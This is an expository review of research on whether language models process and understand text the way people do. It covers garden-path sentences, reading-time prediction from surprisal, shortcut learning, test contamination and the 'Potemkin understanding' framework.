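Psychologists often test whether a model shows the same effect as people, where an effect is a difference between two conditions. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *CogBattery* that this can be a very weak test of how human-like a model is. They gave 54 open models text versions of 13 standard psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data.

In one memory task, the test-taker sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which resemble a match without being one. Both people and the models wrongly reported a match more often on lures than on other non-matching letters. But the models made this mistake on 32.8% of the other non-matching letters, compared with 7.1% for people. The models also barely distinguished real matches from lures. They reported a match only 4.8 percentage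 points more often on real matches than on lures, compared with 36.7 points for people.

The Stroop task gave a similar result. The test-taker has to name a color while ignoring a word that names a different one. The conflict raised people's error rate by 5 percentage points and the models' by 37. People and models both showed the Stroop effect, but it was about seven times as large in the models, so they were not behaving much like people.

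Hou and colleagues also asked for confidence ratings on general knowledge questions. People rated a correct answer above an incorrect one 71% of the time and models did so 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. For 41 models with usable answer probabilities, those probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect answers 76% of the time. The probabilities evidently contained information about accuracy that the stated ratings did not reflect. Similarly, small models' judgments of grammar were less accurate than the probabilities they gave to sentences.

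Larger models did not consistently answer more like people. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the excess Stroop errors mostly disappeared, but the excess false alarms on ordinary letters did not.

These tests do not measure comprehension, and the models took slightly different versions from people. The earlier letters stayed visible to the models, so their false alarms cannot be failures of memory in the human sense. Some models may have misunderstood the instructions. The excess remained among the 32 models that scored above chance, but most of those were still close to guessing. No people took the text versions, each model gave only one answer per step, and Hou and colleagues did not test any closed models.

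The tasks are useful because they separate the direction of an effect from its size and from the errors behind it, which comprehension studies also need to do. In the dispute over 40 short puzzles, people and some weaker models both did worse on verbs such as "kiss". To find out whether they did so for the same reason, researchers would have to compare how much worse each group did, how each did on the other verbs, and which wrong answers each gave.

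### Averages, individuals and models trained to fit

A model's ratings can correlate highly with average human ratings and still differ greatly from them. If people rate three sentences 20, 50 and 80 and a model rates them 45, 50 and 55, the correlation is 1, although the model barely distinguishes the sentences. R² is also the same for positive and negative correlations, so a model that reversed every human rating would also score 1. Researchers can catch such cases by reporting the average size of the gap between human and model ratings alongside the correlation.

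A model's average ratings can also agree with people's while the relations between sentences differ. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had 211 students and several models rate sentences containing sarcasm, idioms, slang and other kinds of language on 40 questions, such as whether the sentence was sarcastic. GPT-4's average ratings for each kind of sentence had correlations of 0.60 to 0.90 with the students' averages.

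Bollepally and colleagues then measured the distance between the ratings of each pair of sentences, and correlated those distances between people and models. This tests whether sentences that people rate similarly also get similar ratings from a model. In their first study, GPT-4's correlations with people ranged from 0.50 to 0.85. A small Llama model's correlation was about 0.01 on sarcastic sentences, which is almost no relationship. Among three Gemma models, the larger ones did not match people any better.

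We should expect some drop from the first measure to the second, because averaging over many sentences cancels noise. The size of the remaining gap is also uncertain, because Bollepally and colleagues put the match between two halves of the students at 0.95 to 1.00 in one passage and at 0.75 to 0.85 in another. GPT-4's best results reach the lower range.

A model can match the label distribution perfectly and still answer unlike any individual person. Suppose ten sentences share an ambiguity, and half of the people always take the first reading while the other half always take the second. Every sentence then splits people 50 to 50. A model that picks a reading at random each time would match all ten distributions, but it would give the same reading all ten times, as each person does, in only about one run in 500. To detect this difference, researchers need each participant's full set of answers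 so they can check whether answers to different sentences are correlated in the same way for people and models.

Hou and colleagues compared how scores on different tasks were correlated in people and in models. Among 345 people, those who did well on one of two working-memory tasks tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.32. Among the models, the correlation was 0.08. Across all five tasks that these people had taken, however, the difference between people and models could have been due to chance.

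Finally, if developers train a model on human answers, a good fit to similar answers mainly shows that the training worked. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on people's responses in psychology experiments. On *CogGym*'s text experiments, its R² was 0.42, while Meta's chat version of the same Llama model reached 0.48. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Centaur's training, because the chat version had also been trained to follow instructions. But Centaur's training did not give it an advantage over the chat version on these experiments.

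Ordinary models' training data may also include published human results. Gemini 3.1 Pro could name the exact paper behind 29 of 175 *CogGym* experiments from the materials alone, although the models' recall of titles was not significantly related to how well they matched people. The safest test uses new items, with human answers collected after the model's training ended.

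## Checking whether models find the same sentences hard

Sentences that people regularly get wrong are a better test of whether a model reads as people do than sentences that everyone gets right. The text largely determines the correct answer, whereas a mistake depends more on how the reader arrived at it. For example, two pupils who both work out that 305 − 178 is 127 may have used different methods, since every correct method gives that answer. If both answer 273, they probably both subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column.

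Shared difficulty is still indirect evidence. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so two readers can easily make the same mistake for different reasons. A long sentence full of rare words might be hard for almost any system. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) add that a model can match people well overall and still miss the contrast an experiment was designed to test. A more informative test is to change one feature of a sentence at a time and see whether each change affects people and models alike.

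### Garden-path sentences

"While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" is a garden-path sentence. Readers tend to take "the deer" as the thing hunted, then have to revise when they reach "ran", because "the deer" is its subject. When asked afterwards whether the man hunted the deer, many still say yes.

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, tested three explanations, which can all be true at once:

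- Readers fail to undo their first analysis completely. If so, putting the clauses in the other order should help.
- Readers assume whatever is plausible, and men do hunt deer. Replacing the deer with a child should help.
- A verb like "hunt" makes readers look for an object. "Wash" can do without one, since a boy can wash himself, so it should cause fewer errors.

Ten people saw each of 456 sentence–question pairs. The words appeared one at a time, and each person answered only one test question, so nobody could learn to expect the trick. The models got the whole sentence at once, along with a few solved examples of other kinds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and the average probability of the correct answer for models.

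| Sentence | People | Gemma-2-9B | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 13.3 | 14.9 | 8.7 | 68.0 |
| The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted. | 19.8 | 22.4 | 15.7 | 43.6 |
| While the man hunted the child ran into the woods. | 48.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 88.9 |
| The child ran into the woods while the man hunted. | 56.0 | 55.0 | 82.7 | 91.6 |
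| While the boy washed the dog barked loudly. | 30.4 | 20.3 | 22.3 | 91.7 |
| The dog barked loudly while the boy washed. | 63.7 | 46.2 | 82.5 | 99.2 |

The human results support all three explanations, and plausibility mattered more than word order. People correctly answered simple questions, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, 95.4% of the time.

All the models in this study are now out of date. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, came closest to people's accuracy, differing by an average of 7.4 points across the six sentence types. OpenAI's o1-preview, the most accurate model, differed by an average of 42 points. It also did better on the garden-path version of the deer sentence than on the reordered one, while people did slightly worse on the garden-path version.

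Amouyal and colleagues also compared how models and people ranked the sentences by difficulty. Within each model family, larger models ranked the individual items more like people did. Nearly all models ranked the six sentence types much as people did, but that is a weak test. By the paper's figures, o1-preview's ranking of the six types correlates with people's at 0.77. The ranking from OLMo-1B, a small model, has the same correlation at the end of its training, although its scores were all between 45% and 52% and it may have been close to guessing.

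#### What counts as an error

Amouyal and colleagues scored "yes" as wrong throughout, but they acknowledge that the strict answer to the deer question is "not necessarily". A reader who analyzes the sentence correctly may still suppose that the man was hunting the deer. That would explain why people answered "yes" 80% of the time for the reordered deer sentences, even though nothing in them misleads a reader.

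A second task supports this interpretation of the errors. When asked to split each sentence into two simple ones, almost all the models correctly split more than 90% of the reordered sentences. They could evidently work out who did what, so many of their wrong answers to the questions were probably inferences about what was likely. They made more mistakes when splitting garden-path sentences, which suggests that they did misread the structure of some of those.

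The washing sentences give the best evidence that people and models share a difficulty with structure, because the correct answer to them is clearly "no". The garden-path order lowered accuracy by 33 points for people, 26 for Gemma-2-9B and 60 for GPT-4.

The human baseline varies between experiments. In two earlier experiments, in which each participant answered many questions, people got 29% and 56% right on garden-path sentences like the deer one, compared with 13.3% here. Amouyal and colleagues suspect that those participants adapted to the task. Against a baseline of 56%, Gemma-2-9B would look very unlike a human reader on these sentences, so comparing the order of difficulty is safer than comparing scores.

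### Models that are too weak or too strong

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, a follow-up by the same team, covers seven difficult structures and 31 models, including GPT-5. Each difficult sentence had an easier partner, and people did better on the easier one. The models usually did too, except for very weak ones, which did badly on both sentences, and very strong ones, which did well on both. The team calls the range between these extremes the "sweet spot".

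That range varies with sentence structure. In "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain", people confuse the two similar nouns, and only 36.9% correctly answered that the barber did not climb. GPT-5 was always right, even with its reasoning set to low effort. At the same setting, it averaged only 46.8% on four kinds of garden-path sentence, where people averaged 25.8%. The team guesses that most of the other structures strain working memory, which models have plenty of, while garden-path sentences require a reader to discard an interpretation.

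With high reasoning effort, GPT-5's accuracy on sentences like the deer one rose from 32% to 87%. The much stronger models released since then probably make even fewer errors.

The label "too strong" fits some results better than others. The 90-billion-parameter Llama model did no worse on the garden-path deer sentences than on their easier partners, but it got only 25% of them right. The gap between the two kinds of sentence was only about six points for people, so small differences between models may be noise.

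### Adding arithmetic to the sentence

Another approach is to make reading harder and see whether models respond as people do. Psychologists have found that people rely more on plausibility when they are distracted, so a distracted person who hears "The cocktail blended the bartender" may assume that the bartender did the blending.

Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, put the parts of sums between the words of a sentence, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". In the dual task, the model solved the sums and then answered a question such as "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" One control condition used the same mixed text but let the model ignore the sums, and another used the sentence alone.

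They tested seven models, all since superseded. For GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, having to solve the sums generally lowered accuracy more on implausible sentences than on plausible ones, beyond any effect of the jumble. The effect was small for o3-mini and o4-mini, whose accuracy stayed close to 100%. The other four models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3) did about as badly on implausible sentences whether or not they had to solve the sums.

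When they also had sums to solve, the three affected models had their highest error rates on implausible sentences such as "The chef sent the friend to the gift". The main words in that sentence, "chef, send, friend, gift", suggest an ordinary event, so the models may have relied on the main words and their order when under load. They also leaned toward answering "yes", but this cannot fully explain the errors, because the gap between plausible and implausible sentences also widened on questions where "yes" was correct.

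Emura and Sugawara also ran a small version of the experiment with people. Of 33 participants, 14 remained after exclusions. They were more accurate on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, by 2.5 points with the sentence alone, 3.5 with sums they could ignore, and 6.4 with sums they had to solve. The direction matches the three models' results, but the sample was too small for statistical tests.

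It is uncertain whether the sums use up anything in a model that corresponds to human working memory. The dual task also has more complicated instructions, which could cause errors on their own. Emura and Sugawara cannot explain why GPT-4o's behavior changed but that of the closely related GPT-4.1 did not.

### Predicting reading time from surprisal

Reading times can show difficulty even when the reader ends up with the right answer. Researchers measure them by tracking people's eyes or by self-paced reading, in which participants press a key to reveal each word. According to surprisal theory, the time a word takes rises in proportion to its surprisal. To test how well a model's surprisal predicts reading times, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, used a regression that amounts to this:

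T(t) = b₀ + b₁S(t) + b₂S(t−1) + b₃S(t−2) + c₀L(t) + c₁L(t−1) + c₂L(t−2) + d₀F(t) + d₁F(t−1) + d₂F(t−2) + error

Here T is the average time people spend on word *t*, S is surprisal, L is the word's length and F is its frequency in the language. The equation includes the two preceding words because a difficult word often slows people down on the words after it. The researchers fit the equation with and without S(t) and compare the log-likelihoods, which measure how probable each version makes the observed times. The gain from including S(t) shows how much the model's surprisal explains beyond length, frequency and the preceding words.

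If b₁ is 2 milliseconds per bit, a word with probability 1/1024 should take 18 milliseconds longer than an equally long and common word with probability 1/2, because it has 9 more bits of surprisal.

#### Why larger models came to fit worse

At first, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. From around 2022, studies of more powerful models found the opposite. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) reported that larger models predicted reading times less well. This was partly because the models predicted names much better than people did.

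In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen attribute the reversal to two kinds of memory. The first is long-term knowledge. A model that has learned where Elvis Presley was born will give "Tupelo" a high probability in a sentence about his birthplace, but many readers won't expect the word. An English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion, which is 150,000 times as many.

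The second is short-term memory. When a passage repeats, large models give the repeated words a probability close to 1, but people predict them much less well, and read them more slowly, than they would if they remembered the passage word for word. People also sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because the nearby "table" interferes with "keys". Models make this kind of error much less often.

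Oh and Linzen therefore propose building less superhuman models for research on reading. Developers could train them on no more text than a person encounters, remove facts that most readers do not know, or make earlier words fade from the models' memory. They could also change the training so that a model spreads probability across city names in general instead of concentrating it on the one right city.

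Some evidence supports this. In one study Oh and Linzen cite, models trained on about two billion tokens (words or parts of words) predicted reading times best. Several experiments improved the fit by limiting models' access to earlier words, but another found that fading memory made the fit worse. Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence observational and preliminary. They recommend asking readers which facts they know and then checking whether that knowledge affects their reading times.

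#### Reading times on garden-path sentences

Models underestimate human difficulty most severely on garden-path sentences. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) gives the example "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", in which somebody fed the girl lamb. People took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the next two words in such sentences than in clearer versions with "who was fed". GPT-2's surprisal was only about 4 bits higher, which predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds at 2 milliseconds per bit.

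Models' surprisal may be too low because they can track several analyses of a sentence at once, while people commit to one. Timkey and colleagues tested this with models that build explicit sentence structures and can keep anywhere from one to 1,000 of them. Keeping fewer structures increased the predicted delay, but it remained far too small, even when the researchers removed the correct analysis. They conclude that people probably spend extra time repairing their analysis, which surprisal does not capture. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) similarly attributes the difficulty to revising beliefs about the sentence's structure.

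Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, showed that surprisal can account for most of the delay if the model is trained for it. They trained GPT-2 further on human reading times for garden-path sentences and tested it on new ones. Before this training, the smallest GPT-2 predicted 7% to 19% of the human delay at the word after the disambiguating one, depending on the construction. After training, it predicted 73% to 83%.

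This rescues surprisal theory, but if researchers can train a model to produce whatever surprisal would fit the reading times, it is unclear what result could refute the theory. Yoshida and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They did find a limit to what the training could fit. It captured at most 22% of the delay at "attacked" in "the reporter that the senator attacked", compared with "the reporter that attacked the senator". Psychologists usually attribute that delay to memory.

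### Human-like layers inside large models

The reading-time studies that found larger models less human-like used the models' final predictions. A language model computes a prediction in a series of steps called layers, and researchers can extract a provisional prediction from each layer. Kuribayashi and colleagues did this for 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters. On a set of stories that people had read at their own pace, surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved the fit to reading times about three times as much as surprisal from the last fifth. When they used each model's best layer, larger models generally fit reading times at least as well as smaller ones.

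Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, point out that Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer for each dataset and measured its fit on the same data. This may favor large models, which usually have more layers to choose from. But picking a layer that fit well by luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, because on reading data, typically around 80% of the inner layers in the billion-parameter models beat the best final-layer result from the same model family.

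The pattern also varied with the task and the language. Later layers did better when people had to choose which of two words could continue a sentence, a slower task that requires more use of context. On one such dataset, larger models did worse even with their best layers. Larger models also remained worse in several of the 13 languages with eye-tracking data. According to *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026), later work by Kuribayashi and others found that deeper layers fit better on sentences with difficult syntax.

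Using held-out data, Riccio and Maturo found that people read a word more slowly when the model's prediction of it settled in a later layer, even when the final surprisal was the same. Accounting for this improved the fit to reading times slightly, but the improvement varied between sets of texts, so it is not yet clear how general the effect is.

These results show that large models contain predictions that resemble people's, but those predictions use less context than the full model's. The earlier the layer, the more its surprisal resembled that of a model that predicts each word from only the previous one. This agrees with the finding of *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026), since n-gram models use only the last few words to predict the next.

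### When a better reader is a worse model of readers

A model that scores higher at reading can therefore be a worse stand-in for a human reader. Yoshida and colleagues showed the reverse within a single model, the smallest GPT-2. After the extra training, it predicted text less well. Its surprisal rose by about 0.6 bits per word on one set of stories, and its accuracy on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences fell from 82% to 80%. Yet its surprisal predicted how long people spend reading ordinary text better than before.

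Most of the evidence for this conclusion comes from studies of reading times, and most of those studies used old models such as GPT-2, OPT and Pythia. Outside researchers cannot repeat the analysis on most of today's leading models because they have no access to the models' word probabilities.

On comprehension questions, more capable models are not always more human-like. Among the open models in the seven-structure study, larger ones generally ranked the structures by difficulty more as people did. o4-mini, a fairly capable reasoning model, had the highest correlation with people, at 0.93. But some of the strongest models, like some of the weakest, did not show the gap that people show between the hard and easy versions. Reading difficulty and misunderstanding may also be partly separate. Amouyal and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between Gemma-2-9B's surprisal at the word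 that reveals a garden path, such as "ran", and how many people answered the question about that sentence correctly.

Evidence from brain activity is mixed. Several studies found that larger models predicted it better, but some of them used the models' internal vectors, which are longer in larger models and so give a regression more predictors. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) reports that larger models do worse once researchers control for vector length. By contrast, in the few CogGym experiments on everyday reasoning with accuracy figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match people better where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs.

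## What a score at or above the human level shows

When a model matches or beats the human baseline by more than sampling error could explain, people often reason in three steps:

1. People who pass this test understand what they read.
2. The model passes the test.
3. So the model understands what it reads.

People who score well on a test of understanding usually understand the material, but it doesn't follow that a model with the same score does, because the model is not a person. Similarly, a clock that shows the right time is usually working, but one that stopped at 3:15 also shows the right time at 3:15, so you have to look again later to tell them apart.

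*On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) examines a similar argument in neuroscience. Researchers often reason that if a neural network's behavior or activity correlates with people's, the network does what people do. The converse is safer to claim, that a system that does what people do should produce data like theirs. Inferring the first claim from the second is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. The inference fails because very different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs.

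Guest and Martin also note that researchers apply the rule selectively. An image classifier may match people on ordinary photographs but label a subtly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon. If matching people on photographs implied seeing as people do, this error should count against the match. Researchers usually conclude instead that the classifier needs to be modified.

The three-step argument is valid only with the added premise that anything that passes the test understands. That premise is false, because a program with a copy of the answer key would pass without understanding. A more realistic premise is that a model without understanding would be unlikely to pass, which makes the conclusion probable at best. Suppose we initially give a model a 50% chance of understanding, and assume that any model that understands will pass. If models without understanding pass half the time, a pass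 raises the probability of understanding to 67%. If they pass one time in a hundred, it rises to 99%. The strength of a high score as evidence therefore depends on how easily a model could get it without understanding.

### Shortcuts

A simple classifier could label most SNLI items correctly from the second sentence alone, but a model given both sentences may not rely on the same clues. To find out whether it does, researchers write items on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

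In 2019, Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen used a test called HANS to check whether models relied on shortcuts, such as answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. That shortcut works for many ordinary items, but "The lawyer was thanked by the clerk" does not entail "The lawyer thanked the clerk." After learning from MultiNLI's training items, BERT scored about 84% on that benchmark. On HANS items where the words overlapped but the first sentence did not entail the second, it was right less than 20% of the time, although guessing would have scored 50%. It was almost always right when the words overlapped and the correct answer was "entailment."

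Researchers can also corrupt the training data. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* describes an experiment in which BERT learned from sentences made meaningless in this way and still did implausibly well on meaningful ones. Nobody could learn to draw inferences from meaningless sentences, so BERT had probably picked up statistical cues that remained after the corruption.

The same survey argues that accuracy falls quickly on unfamiliar kinds of text, but one of its examples supports this only weakly. In a test of inferences between sentences from computer science papers, RoBERTa had an F1 of 77.2, compared with 79.8 for people without expertise and 89.3 for experts. RoBERTa's score fell by only about two points when the test moved to a different branch of computer science.

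Unlike BERT and RoBERTa, today's models usually answer without training on a test's own labeled examples, so they have less chance to learn the clues in any one dataset. But an experiment on abstract puzzles shows that they can still find shortcuts in the test items.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used 480 puzzles in which the solver sees a few grids of colored squares before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Models and people gave both the finished grid and the rule in words. OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right and people got 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or used a pattern the designers hadn't intended, compared with about 7% of people's correct grids.

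In one puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed the rarest colors, sorted them by their code numbers and took the second smallest, which happened to be the right color. People could not have done this, because they saw pictures while the models received grids of numbers. Some of the difference between people and models may therefore come from the format. The share of unintended rules behind people's correct grids is also uncertain, because about 19% of the rules were missing or too unclear to classify. In the unlikely case that all of those were unintended, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's.

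These puzzles do not test reading, and later models are much stronger than o3. But the method would suit a comprehension test. A researcher could ask people and models which part of the text supports each answer, and count how many right answers come with a relevant reason.

### Contamination

A language model could get a perfect score on a published test from memory alone. The answer key to a test of 100 questions with four options each takes up only 25 bytes, which any language model can store. The best check for memorization is to test the model on items written after its training ended. If researchers can't write new items, they can alter existing ones.

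Rewording the questions is the mildest way to alter a test. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* compares two studies of diagnostic quizzes from medical journals. In the first, the researchers rephrased the quizzes, and Claude 3.5 scored 76.8%, beating two of three medical experts. In the second, they left the quizzes as published, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored over 90%, beating all four experts. The second team acknowledged that its models might have seen some of the material in training, which makes the higher score harder to interpret. Because the two studies used different models and quizzes, the difference between their scores does not measure contamination.

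A model that remembers a case may recognize it in new words, so a stricter check is to change the case so that the correct answer changes too. *CORE* (2025) gives an example with the rational root theorem. If a fraction in lowest terms solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, its numerator divides the constant term and its denominator divides the leading coefficient. GPT-4o stated the theorem correctly, but when a problem swapped the numerator and the denominator, it followed the familiar pattern and got the problem wrong. GPT-4o is an old model, and this is a single example, but a test made only of standard problems would have missed the error.

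New and altered items need their own human baseline because they may be harder than the old ones. Suppose a model scores 95% on the old items and 85% on the new ones. If people drop from 90% to 80%, the new items are probably harder for everyone, and the model shows no sign of having memorized the old ones. If people stay at 90%, memorization is a likely explanation for the model's drop, and the model also scores below people on the new items.

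### Models that developers select for passing

A model that has never seen a test may still score well on it because developers used that test to choose the model. They try many designs, compare them on benchmarks and keep those that score best. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, liken this to natural selection and conclude that a model's success differs from that of a learner picked at random. Similarly, someone with 720 stopped clocks, each set to a different minute on the dial, can always pick one that shows the right time.

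Suppose a model without understanding has a 2% chance of passing a test through some lucky quirk. If developers try 100 such models, whose quirks are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 87%.

Chemla and Nefdt mainly address whether language models can settle debates about how children learn language, but their argument also applies, within limits, to tests of understanding. If understanding is the easiest way to pass many different tests, selection will favor models that understand. Natural selection also produced human readers, so a history of selection doesn't show that a model lacks understanding. Because of selection, though, a pass counts for more on a test that developers could not have used to choose the model.

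### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a general account of when a test made for people also works for models. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

They first argue that short exams work for people because a person can misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone might think that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5, and all of that person's haikus will be wrong in the same way. If this were the only mistake people made about haikus, one question about the middle line would be enough to find out who understood them.

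"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations people can have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions for which anyone in *F*ₕ who answers all of them correctly must have the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers a keystone correctly but its interpretation differs from *f*\* elsewhere. For example, it might get a haiku's middle line right but also accept haikus with nine lines.

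A keystone is therefore valid for models if the interpretations models can have are the same as those people can have. In Mancoridis and colleagues' framework this condition is sufficient but not necessary, although they write that such tests are valid *only* if models misunderstand in ways that mirror human misunderstandings. For example, a model that accepted only haikus about frogs would misunderstand the concept in a way no person does, but a test that included a haiku about snow would reveal this. The test is invalid only if a model can pass it with a wrong interpretation. This is more likely when the misunderstandings are unfamiliar, because test designers have no reason to look for them.

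#### What they measured

Mancoridis and colleagues took definitions as their keystones, on the assumption that a person who can define a haiku understands what one is. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. They then gave each model three kinds of task on the concepts it had defined correctly:

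| Task | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | about 28% |
| Generate | Write an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity" | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a section missing | 40% |

The paper gives the classification rate as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate on yes/no questions, so that guessing would score 1. The doubled figure can be read as the share of items on which the model guessed. A model that knew the answer to 45% of the items and guessed on the rest would get about 28% of all items wrong. But readers can easily mistake 0.55 for the share of wrong answers.

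A second experiment tested whether models gave consistent answers. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether its own output was an example. Overall, the two answers conflicted about 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but less than 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model.

In a third, models that had answered a question correctly wrote related questions, answered them, and graded the answers. Some of the answers were deliberately wrong, so a model could not do well by approving everything. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since either the answer or the grade must be mistaken. But a careless slip would also produce a conflict. In one case, Claude wrote a puzzle about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that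 they were third cousins, and then did not accept its own answer. Many people who know what a cousin is would also lose track of these relationships.

#### Objections

The most serious objection is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that students often memorize definitions they can't use. If people who define a concept correctly also fail to apply it, definitions aren't keystones for people either. The author guesses that people would make fewer errors than the models but wishes for a human baseline to confirm it.

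Such a baseline could change the result considerably, because some of the tasks are hard. One is to construct a game with a three-by-three table of payoffs, all of them different, and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes in which nobody can gain without someone else losing). Another is to write a text that shows two psychological biases and avoids a third. Someone who understands these concepts could easily make a mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make. These examples show that some of the failures are strange, but not how many are.

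They also considered the objection that one definition is too little to establish understanding. In a simulation, they required models to answer some classification questions correctly as well, then checked whether the models could answer ten more. The extra requirement helped only modestly. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, since someone with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly will get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

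The experiments are also less relevant to real exams than the theory suggests. In a game theory exam, students have to solve games, not just define terms. A model that could define concepts but not use them would fail. The high error rates are good evidence against inferring understanding from a fluent explanation, but much weaker evidence against inferring it from a long and varied test.

#### Newer models

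Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, have since tested self-agreement in ten models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 12 kinds of test covering 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging their own examples of a concept and 0.67 when judging their own non-examples. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and 0.69, so newer models still contradict themselves sometimes.

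A model's measured consistency seems to depend heavily on the test. GPT-4o was the least consistent model in the 2025 experiment, but in the new one it was close to perfect on several tests of the same general type. Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that more consistent models were more likely to repeat medical errors that doctors had identified, even after accounting for the models' scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict errors on that concept. With only ten models, the pattern could reflect another difference between them, such as a tendency to approve whatever they read. A model can be consistent and still be wrong, so consistency is at most one sign of understanding.

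Two other papers from late 2026 found similar gaps, though they did not repeat the define-and-apply tasks. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models recognize what a character knows with how well they use that to predict or judge the character's behavior. On one benchmark, the gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points. A Llama model recognized mental states 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the behavior questions correctly. On a second benchmark, the gap was at most 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better at a more applied task. Prompting recovered some of the lost accuracy.

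*KLEAR* (2026), a set of Korean questions, keeps the required knowledge the same while making it harder to apply. None of the eight models tested did better at the hardest level than at the middle one. When the prompt supplied the knowledge, accuracy at the hardest level ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%, so the remaining gap was small for the best model and large for the worst.

People also find it harder to apply knowledge than to recite it, so this gap may resemble human misunderstanding. But the results show that a high score on questions about facts or definitions is a poor guide to how well a model will apply them.

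### Stating what the test measures

Nobody can assess a test's construct validity until its designer has said what ability it is meant to measure. Schlangen complains that benchmark designers rarely say this. In his own sketch of such an ability, a reader combines knowledge of the language with knowledge of the world to build a model of the situation a text describes.

His example is "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of styrofoam." In a Winograd question, the reader only has to say what "it" refers to, and a model can sometimes get that right by word association. To measure whether the reader has pictured the scene, the test should also include questions about which object is now broken, what would have happened to a steel table, and whether the ball needed to be heavy. A model relying on one association would be unlikely to get all of these right.

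Schlangen also notes that the large benchmarks mostly use written text that a stranger can understand. Everyday conversation depends more on shared surroundings and history, and listeners can interrupt to ask what the speaker meant. A score above the human baseline on SuperGLUE therefore can't show that a model understands language in general, even if every item is sound and the model has a good reason for every answer.

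### What understanding requires

People who agree that a test is good and that a model scored high on it can still disagree about whether the model understands, because they mean different things by "understand".

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate. In their best-known argument, they imagine an octopus that taps a cable between two people on separate islands. It learns to predict their messages so well that it can impersonate one of them. Then the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it cannot work out what would help.

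The argument's strength is that text alone never shows the octopus what any word stands for. But it applies only to systems trained purely to predict text, and many current models also learn from images, human feedback and the results of running code. The story's prediction that the octopus couldn't help someone fend off a bear with sticks also looks doubtful now. Today's chatbots usually give sensible advice about this, although the story itself is now in the kind of text they learn from.

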